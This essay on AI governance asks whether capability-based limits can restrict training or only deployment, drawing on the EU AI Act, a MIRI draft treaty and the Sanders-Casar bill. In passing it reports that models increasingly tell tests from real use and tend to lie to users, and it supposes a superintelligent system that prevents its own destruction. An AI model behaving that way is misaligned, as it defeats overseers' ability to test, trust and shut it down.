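# Whether capability-based AI limits can constrain training or only deployment

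## What can be limited, and at which point in a model's life

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each consists of weights, a very large set of learned numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Governments and companies that want to limit these models have mostly used either training compute or capability as the measure. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Capability is what the model can do, such as give real help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon.

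Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, as Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies' own safety policies mostly set thresholds by capability rather than compute, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association.

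A developer can estimate a model's training compute from its plans, before training begins. Governments often learn of a model's capabilities only after training, or even after deployment, as Belfield (2025) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Lawyers call a rule ex ante if it applies before the thing it governs exists, and ex post if it applies afterwards. A compute rule can easily be ex ante, but people disagree about whether a capability rule can be. Following that disagreement takes some knowledge of how models are made.

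### The stages of a frontier model

A frontier training run begins with a plan and a very large order for chips. At this point a regulator can observe data centres, power supply, and chips from a supply chain in which, by Belfield's count, many steps have only one to three companies. The regulator can estimate the size of the planned run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned training time. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, ten thousand of them would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over five weeks, though real clusters run slower.

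A regulator could restrict a training run before it starts. Belfield sketches requirements that tighten over time. Companies would first have to notify the government of a planned run, later submit a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe), and eventually get approval before starting, as some high-risk biology experiments and rocket launches do now. Governments could also allow only companies that comply to accumulate chips. The weak point is that these rules depend on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check that the figures are accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant run.

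The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A regulator with access to data-centre usage reports could track the total compute used as training proceeds. Belfield describes one proposal for detecting undeclared runs, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be running an unreported computation, though the auditor does not learn what the computation is.

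Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model that they or an outside tester can examine, and they track perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Limits can therefore apply during training as well as before it. A regulator could order a halt when training reaches a set amount of compute or when a checkpoint reaches a set test result. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity and commit not to cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

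Post-training turns the raw predictor into a useful model. It includes training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They also cited estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because many parties fine-tune the same base model many times. The AI Act's recitals instead count the compute used for everything that enhances the model before deployment.

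A limit on pre-training alone now covers less of what makes models more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reads OpenAI's published perplexity graph as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. If he is right, a limit based only on pre-training would have registered almost no change over a period in which the products changed enormously. A regulator could in principle forbid particular kinds of post-training, such as further reinforcement learning on a model that already scores close to a danger threshold. But it would need to know the work was happening, and post-training is easier to miss than a months-long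 run on a giant cluster.

Developers test a model throughout its development, but the fullest tests come near the end. A capability evaluation is meant to establish what the model can do, and a serious one includes elicitation, which uses prompting, tools and further training to try to bring out the model's full ability. A regulator can observe the results if the company shares them or lets a government body run its own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute runs such tests by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to require them. At this point, a regulator could forbid the next step, whether release or more training. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world risk, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

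A company can use a model internally before releasing it to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it, where it performs tasks and generates value. They stress that the internal version can be very different from the public one. Staff may use a "helpful-only" variant, which complies with any request, and may give it write access to experimental code or the power to launch training runs. Outsiders see almost none of this, because the users, independent researchers, journalists and rivals who usually reveal information about a product have no access. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. A rule could forbid certain internal uses or require safeguards for them, but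 the regulator would first have to find out that the system exists.

External deployment is the easiest stage to regulate by law. Customers reach the model through an app or a programming interface, and problems tend to become visible. Belfield's version of a "release gate" would let a regulator withhold authorisation, or require more tests, stronger safeguards or further post-training before release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also restrict or withdraw it later. Existing compute rules contribute little at this stage. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the regimes that use training-compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference, the computation done when people use the model.

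Limits can also apply to a model's weights, which exist as files from the first checkpoint on, so someone could copy them long before anyone decides on release. A regulator can set a security standard and inspect how a company guards the weights. Belfield cites a five-level scale from RAND, the American research organisation, and reports that when he wrote, in September 2024, no company met level three, which means security likely to thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders. A regulator can also forbid publication. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring.

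### Thresholds, caps and limits

A rule can use either measure in more than one way. The biggest difference is whether reaching the threshold triggers duties or requires the activity to stop.

| Kind of rule | What it measures | What happens at the line | When someone can first apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Training compute | Legal duties begin, such as notification and testing | At the planning stage |
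| Compute cap | Training compute | Training may go no further | At the planning stage |
| Capability limit | What the model can do | Extra safeguards, a pause, or a ban on the next step | Once there is a model or checkpoint to test; earlier only by forecast |
| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | The activity may not proceed until the estimated risk falls | At any stage in principle, but the estimates are unreliable |

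Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a division of labour that much of the later debate takes for granted. They picture a chain from compute to capability to risk. Each link is closer to the harm people care about and harder to measure. Compute is easy to measure early but a very imperfect guide to danger, so they would use it as an initial filter to pick out models that need a closer look. Capability is the better guide, and they make it the key trigger for extra safety measures, including fast responses such as a pause. (Their term is "capability threshold", which is one form of capability limit.)

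Risk thresholds would be ideal if anyone could estimate the risks. Other industries can do this; under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to calculate such probabilities. For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

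Koessler and colleagues apply this scheme to "high-stakes" decisions, and their examples include starting a large training run as well as releasing a model. Their definition of a capability threshold does not confine it to release. They also say that compute is too crude a measure to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a compute cap would use it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead makes compute the primary trigger for a pause in development, arguing that capability evaluations miss failure modes nobody has thought of, whereas a compute figure is objective and allows early intervention. Neither side claims its measure is perfect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured in practice.

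The main reason to replace compute limits with capability limits is that compute limits become less effective over time. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed FLOP cap allows increasingly capable models. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. Distributed training, which spreads a run over many smaller sites, threatens the first condition, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, threatens the second. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. Even *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that innovation would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and it proposes that an expert panel revise the number,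 guided by capability evaluations. A capability limit avoids this problem because a model that crosses it, for example by being able to help with a serious cyberattack, is covered however little compute was used to train it.

### The question

Capability-based limits may take effect late in a model's life. A limit constrains training if it can prevent a run from starting or continuing, and constrains only deployment if it first takes effect once the model is finished. A compute cap constrains training, at least on paper, because a regulator can check a planned run against it. A ban on selling models with a dangerous capability constrains only deployment by this definition, though it might also deter a developer from paying for the run, depending on the developer's own forecast of what the model will be able to do. A rule that stops a run when a checkpoint reaches a given ability does constrain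 training, because it acts before the model is finished, even though the checkpoint's weights already exist.

People who work on the problem fall into roughly four camps. Critics of capability limits say they can govern only deployment, because nobody can establish that an ability exists until some model has it, and by then the dangerous weights exist. Defenders of compute thresholds would use training compute to select models for close examination, then use the results to determine what the developer may do next. Advocates of capability limits on development think that forecasts, checkpoint tests and measures such as perplexity make it possible to stop a run before the dangerous ability appears. A fourth camp prefers to regulate release and use because its members think most harm happens there, so they don't consider it a failure if a limit applies only to deployment.

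## The argument that capability limits end up governing only deployment

Critics of capability limits mostly agree that capability is what matters. Belfield, who builds his own scheme on compute thresholds, grants that it would be "more direct" to regulate by specific capabilities and risks. The objection is about timing. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A capability limit applies to a model only once someone has measured what the model can do.
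2. Measuring what a model can do requires having the model.
3. The model exists only after training.
4. So the earliest thing the limit can forbid is the model's use or release.

Belfield calls it "untenable" for governments to learn what a model can do only after its training or deployment if its capabilities could do serious harm or someone could steal it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reach the same view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they start out more alarmed about AI. They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. "We would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system," they write. They want some of the strictest limits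 on offer, but gave up capability as the measure because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project published a harsher version of this argument on 30 November 2026. They were responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had just outlined legislation that included risk assessments before training and government power to block unsafe models. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, they argued that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. If they are right, capability tests are unreliable as well as late. A model whose dangers go undetected after training will still be approved, so the capability limit would fail even at release, where the four steps above assume it works.

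### What a limit on release leaves out

If the argument is correct and a capability limit takes effect only when a company wants to release a model, the most obvious gap is the weights. A developer that is refused permission to release a dangerous model still has its weights, and if the developer has already published them, refusing permission comes too late. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They conclude that it isn't feasible to stop people using the many that have open weights.

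The developer can also use an unreleased model for its own projects, including designing the model's successor. Scher and colleagues are particularly worried about this use, because a model that could do much of AI research might find more efficient algorithms, which would weaken any limit on hardware. A rule about what companies may offer customers doesn't restrict such internal use.

Theft is half of Belfield's reason for calling the situation untenable. A criminal group or a foreign government could steal a model even if the company fully obeyed a ban on releasing it.

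Finally, a regulator with only a release limit cannot refuse a training run in advance and has to try to contain the result afterwards. Scher and colleagues say that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained", and they argue that containment is harder. If a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training. The controls would have to be more invasive because large training runs happen in a few places, while a copied model can run in a great many.

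A legislature could fill some of these gaps with other rules, such as a security standard for weights or a duty to report internal systems. The critics can reply that those rules would be covering the gaps, while the capability limit itself would still govern only deployment.

### The MIRI draft treaty

Many who accept the argument conclude that limits should apply to what goes into training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Scher and colleagues have since written a much more detailed agreement, with articles, commentary and precedents. The United States and China would lead it, and it could last for decades.

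The thing the treaty prohibits is defined by capability. Superintelligence is any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could enforce such a ban by waiting for a positive test, so the treaty relies on a presumption. If a developer trains beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation, the treaty treats the work as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The limits themselves are amounts of compute:

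| Type of training | Amount of compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any run | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Any run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, written approval from inspectors, monitoring |
| Any run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training, including all further training of models that predate the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The main cap is a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues set it low deliberately because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous abilities, and setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its parties already had, and made them scrap dozens of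 large warships. The AI treaty body could change the limits and permit larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

To make the caps enforceable, the treaty would move every cluster larger than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. At their rated speed, sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need around two years to reach the 10²⁴ cap. Someone with the largest cluster allowed outside those facilities therefore could not do much in secret without linking it to others.

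The treaty deals with existing models through a separate cap on post-training. Nobody can prevent people from using these models, but the cap would stop people from improving them much through further training. This works only if no existing model can already cause catastrophic harm. The authors acknowledge that their framework concentrates on preventing training, and that controls on inference would be more intrusive. A compute cap therefore has much the same trouble as a capability limit with dangerous weights that already exist, but it is better at preventing new ones from being trained.

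Scher and colleagues also choose compute for two reasons besides the difficulty of prediction. Operations are relatively easy to define and count, and a numerical limit avoids disputes over what qualitative words mean. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two years, and would then fit under the treaty's compute cap. So the treaty also bans research that would make frontier AI more capable, and it allows monitored runs to use only methods on an approved list. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work on the people with the relevant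 skills, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they aren't excited about it. But the restriction follows from the decision to limit inputs, because ideas are also an input, though much harder to observe than data centres.

The case for compute caps also has a tension. If nobody can predict what a training run will produce, it is hard to see how anyone can know where to set the cap. The answer seems to be that setting a cap requires an easier prediction. The cap rests on the claim that models below 10²⁴ FLOP are not dangerous with current algorithms, and people have already built and used many models of about that size. Applying a capability limit to a frontier run requires a prediction about a model unlike any that exists. This distinction is reasonable and explains why the cap is set below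 the frontier, but drawing it means accepting that existing models provide some evidence about models nobody has trained yet.

The treaty itself uses capability to regulate training. Developers running monitored projects would have to hand over checkpoints on request, and the treaty body could pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Evaluations of models in the monitored range would also inform changes to the caps. The proposal therefore includes a capability trigger that can stop a run before it ends, even though it starts from the premise that capabilities can't be predicted confidently.

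### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The Senate and House versions are in committee, and the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says they are unlikely to pass. The bill contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause, which have different triggers.

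A capability triggers the permanent ban. An early summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The wording was narrower when they unveiled the bill on 23 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a definition that requires AI to exceed human performance across most domains, or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A model would match human performance before exceeding it, so changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" means the ban would apply later.

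Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence among the acts the bill would prohibit. As written, the bill therefore limits training by capability, which shows that a legislature can write such a limit. It would be harder for an official to know in advance that a particular training run would break it.

For the near term, the bill avoids that problem by using a compute threshold. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Until the department had its staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet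 released. An official could apply this rule to a training run planned for next week without predicting what the model would be able to do. People who make the timing argument would expect this, since the sponsors want to forbid a capability but still chose a compute threshold to stop training now.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. They would also need a federal charter and have to give regulators full access to systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The extent to which these powers restrained training would depend on the standard the department used to judge a plan.

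The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. This kind of capability limit is more promising because a system would cross it before reaching the worst danger, and a test could detect that while there was still time to act. The limit is tricky to draft, though. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models already tended to lie to their users, so a broad reading of "deceive humans" might cover models that millions of people use.

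The timing argument looks strongest against the bill's remedies. Companies that broke the ban could have to surrender their technology for destruction, and under the early summary from Sanders and Casar, the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But half of the definition of superintelligence covers systems capable of disempowering humanity. If the agency first learned of such a system from a test, an order to destroy it would work only if the system couldn't prevent its own destruction, and a system that met this definition might be able to.

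The Standard reports that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Recklessness generally concerns the risks a person knowingly took, so prosecutors might not need to show that anyone had measured the model's ability beforehand. But a prosecution would come after the model existed, and any earlier deterrent effect would depend on what developers expected to build.

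Scher and colleagues cite the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans a technology defined by its effects, as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology. But the article they quote forbids using and transferring the weapons and does not mention building them, so it is closer to a limit on deployment. It also covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. An engineer who designs such a laser knows what it is for, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do after they have trained it.

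### Where the argument could fail

The conclusion follows from the four steps only if no usable sign of a capability appears before training ends, and if a rule cannot restrict a training run based on what the previous model can do. Neither assumption is obviously true, and some of the stated premises are too strong.

People can test checkpoints during training, and a finished model can be trained further, so the claim that "the model exists only after training" is not literally true. The critics' better argument is that if a checkpoint test reveals a dangerous ability, the dangerous weights already exist, and halting the run only stops them from getting worse. To prevent the ability from appearing at all, a regulator would have to set the limit below it. The size of that margin depends on how much a model can improve between tests and how much the tests miss, so it matters a great deal whether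 capability can be known before training ends.

Testing a model's capabilities directly requires having the model. But a regulator might estimate what a planned model will be able to do from smaller or earlier ones, as the MIRI treaty does crudely when it sets a safe amount of compute. If such estimates are good enough, a capability limit can apply before the training run starts; otherwise, the critics are right to demand some other trigger.

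Whether a limit can apply before anyone has measured the capability depends partly on how the law assigns the burden of proof. If developers had to submit a safety case before a frontier training run, as Belfield suggests, a developer who knew too little about the model to make that case could not begin the run. This is a serious reply to the timing argument, though people who hoped to avoid using compute as a measure would probably still need it to identify which runs require a safety case.

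Even with all three premises granted, the conclusion doesn't follow unless a test of one model can have consequences for that model alone. Legislators needn't accept this. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A finding about one model could in principle halt work on the next under such a power. (Press accounts of the bill differ, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a power to halt deployment.)

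A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 is narrower. As The News International describes it, a federal judge could suspend a model's release or use only over an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A company spokesperson quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* called it a way to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Both bills respond to the danger a model or company poses, but they differ in what the government may do about it. That difference is a drafting choice that the logic of capability limits doesn't require.

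Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, because they think a trigger based on a model's characteristics, including its training compute, may quickly go out of date. A company's duties can apply throughout training without waiting for a test of any model. This approach mainly changes who is covered, and someone would still have to decide what a regulated company may not build.

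The conclusion that a capability limit can forbid only "use or release" is also ambiguous, because a developer's own use of a model counts as use. A law that covered internal use would apply to some of the most worrying activity while a model was still secret, including work on the next model. Whether a law can cover internal use is partly a legal question and partly depends on finding out what is happening inside the company.

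A narrower version of the argument still holds. A capability limit that applies only after a positive test cannot prevent the first model with the dangerous ability from being created. It may restrict what happens to that model, and it may stop the next one. How bad that is depends on whether serious harm can arise before release, what a limit can do about dangerous weights that already exist, and whether a government will still enforce the limit against a company that has already paid to train the model.

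## The case for using training compute as a trigger for evaluation

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that a capability limit can't be applied until there is a model to test. They use training compute to alert the regulator early to which models will need testing, and they base decisions about which safeguards a model needs and whether its developer may take the next step on the test results.

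Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to give regulators a view of models that might be dangerous and to make companies spend enough on understanding them. They would let some precautions begin at the threshold, as long as regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary.

### Why compute makes a good first filter

Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. They argue that compute is easy to count, known in advance, essential for developing frontier models, and possible for an outsider to check afterwards. Heim and Koessler add that the firms supplying the chips could confirm the amount without revealing how the customer built its model. Using less compute to stay under the threshold is also mostly self-defeating, because with a given method less compute generally produces a weaker model. Because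 large runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

The link between compute and ability rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error. Error falls smoothly as compute rises, while abilities improve less evenly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Versions trained with little compute scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Pistillo and colleagues answer that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

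Jumps like these are a serious problem if regulators use a compute threshold to decide which models are safe, but they matter less if regulators use it only to choose which models to test. Heim and Koessler considered filters more closely tied to risk, such as capability tests or the number of users, but a regulator can't get either early enough.

### The EU rules, from estimate to designation

The EU's AI Act puts this combination into law, with capability as the underlying test. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text consolidated to July 2026, places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model above the 10²⁵ FLOP training threshold has such capabilities unless the company proves otherwise.

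A provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) should work out before training whether it will cross that line. The Commission described two ways to do so in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't binding but will guide its enforcement. One multiplies chips by speed and time, with an allowance for chips running below their rated speed:

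C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the fraction of that speed the run achieves. A company planning to run 20,000 Nvidia H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed would estimate about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would cross the threshold about halfway through the run.

The other method estimates compute from the model's design. For many large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text) used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold.

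The company training that model would have to keep counting after pre-training, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model from the start of pre-training as part of the same model's life. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training text that other models wrote), even if the company discards most of that data. A further 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning would push the model over the threshold. The company may leave out compute spent on safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission also accepts a 30% margin of error, so a company could in good faith report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁵.

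The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Companies allocate chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to notify it based on the estimate they made before the run. But a company that finished its estimate the day before training began could be almost two weeks into the run before the Commission heard of it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed that companies notify when they commit resources to pre-training. They also wanted clearer rules on how certain a company must be that it will cross the threshold.

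A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proving that its model, "exceptionally", doesn't present systemic risks even though it meets the threshold. The Commission accepts forecast benchmark scores as evidence, including forecasts based on scaling laws. So the EU already lets predictions about an unfinished model affect its legal treatment, though here they can only help exempt a model from the stricter rules. Planned safeguards don't count as grounds for exemption, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again.

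The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, such as the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission probably can't use this power on a planned training run, because the Act refers to capabilities that a model *has*, and the provider's duties begin only when the Commission notifies it.

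### Whether notification can stop a run

Article 52 does not require a provider to wait for an answer before it trains. The Commission does expect the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the model from theft, starting when the main pre-training run begins. A company that trained recklessly could therefore break the law long before release, but the Act leaves the company to decide whether to continue training.

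The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The law firm CMS describes draft rules that would also let the Commission appoint independent experts and require access to a model's source code and weights. The threat of a fine might persuade a company to halt a training run, but the Commission's direct remedy is still control of the EU market, and the rules bind only companies that put a model on that market or plan to.

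While it was in force in the United States, Executive Order 14110 would have given the government a lot of information about large training runs, but it didn't require an official to approve them. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, companies had to report both planned and current work on models above 10²⁶ operations. They also had to say how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A separate rule covered the ownership of large computing clusters, whether or not anyone was training on them.

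Under both sets of rules, a regulator could learn of a run early but not stop it. Early notice is still useful, because the regulator can arrange to test checkpoints and can ask about security before there are any weights to steal. To let the regulator delay a run, legislators would have to add a waiting period. Under EU and US merger law, companies must notify the regulator of large mergers and can't complete them until the regulator clears them or a set time passes. An AI law could likewise forbid training past the threshold until the regulator had replied.

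Such a hold would fit Heim and Koessler's idea of precautions that begin at a compute threshold and end when tests show they aren't needed. It is easiest to picture partway through a run, when the regulator could test a checkpoint. Before the run, the regulator would have only forecasts and the company's earlier models to go on. So a compute trigger can ensure that a model's capabilities are considered early, but it can't establish what they are.

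### What a fixed threshold misses as algorithms improve

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold also becomes outdated quickly as algorithms improve. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today is just capable enough to give real help with a serious cyberattack. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the same ability would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. Pistillo and colleagues cite research with a slower rate, in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. The same ability would then take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years.

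At the faster rate, the requirement would fall in a little over four years to 10²³ FLOP, the amount above which the Commission normally counts a text-generating model as general-purpose. The 30% margin of error in companies' estimates equals only about three months of algorithmic progress.

Four invented models, all trained two years from now at the faster rate, show the errors that a fixed threshold would make:

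| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Can help with the cyberattack? | Presumption fixed at 10²⁵ | Presumption plus a capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient chatbot | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Missed | Covered, if someone tests it |
| Video generator | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | Covered needlessly | Exempt once the provider proves its case |
| Small chatbot | 5 × 10²³ | No | Not covered | Not covered |

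The capability test helps with both errors, but it is much better at releasing harmless models from the rules than at catching dangerous ones in time. The video generator's maker knows its own model and wants to escape the rules, so it has a strong incentive to present evidence that the model is harmless. Nobody has the same incentive to report the efficient chatbot. The regulator has to notice it, test it, and find the dangerous ability, and by then the model has been trained and may already be on sale.

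The regulator could instead lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP and identify the efficient chatbot from its training plans. That would also cover the dozens of models that Scher and colleagues counted above that level. Covering them might be acceptable if models above the threshold only have to pass some inexpensive tests, and much harder to defend if they have to meet the full set of systemic-risk duties.

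It isn't clear that the EU's threshold should fall. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the compute used by frontier developers grew by a factor of four to five a year up to May 2024. At that rate, if the leading models use 10²⁵ FLOP in one year, they would use between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ two years later. A model trained with 10²⁵ would then be well behind the leaders, yet the law would still presume that it was among the most advanced. A threshold meant to identify the current frontier should therefore rise over time, although one meant to identify a fixed level of danger should fall. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. It might need to rise if a better understanding of models shows that many above the line pose little risk, or because cheaper compute brings more and more small developers under the rules.

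The EU's legal test depends on what the most advanced models can do. The Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" doesn't refer to a fixed level and that it expects the level to change. This leaves a gap in its power to designate models. In two years, an efficient chatbot could match a model considered dangerous today but fall well short of the most advanced ones, so its capabilities wouldn't be "equivalent" as the Act requires. The Commission might still be able to designate it because of its impact, for example if very many people used it. A backstop defined by a specific dangerous ability would address the problem more directly.

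Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The Commission had given a lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which it would presumably use to designate smaller models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a new number by April, that experts and EU governments wanted an update, and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

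### Capability gains that the count misses

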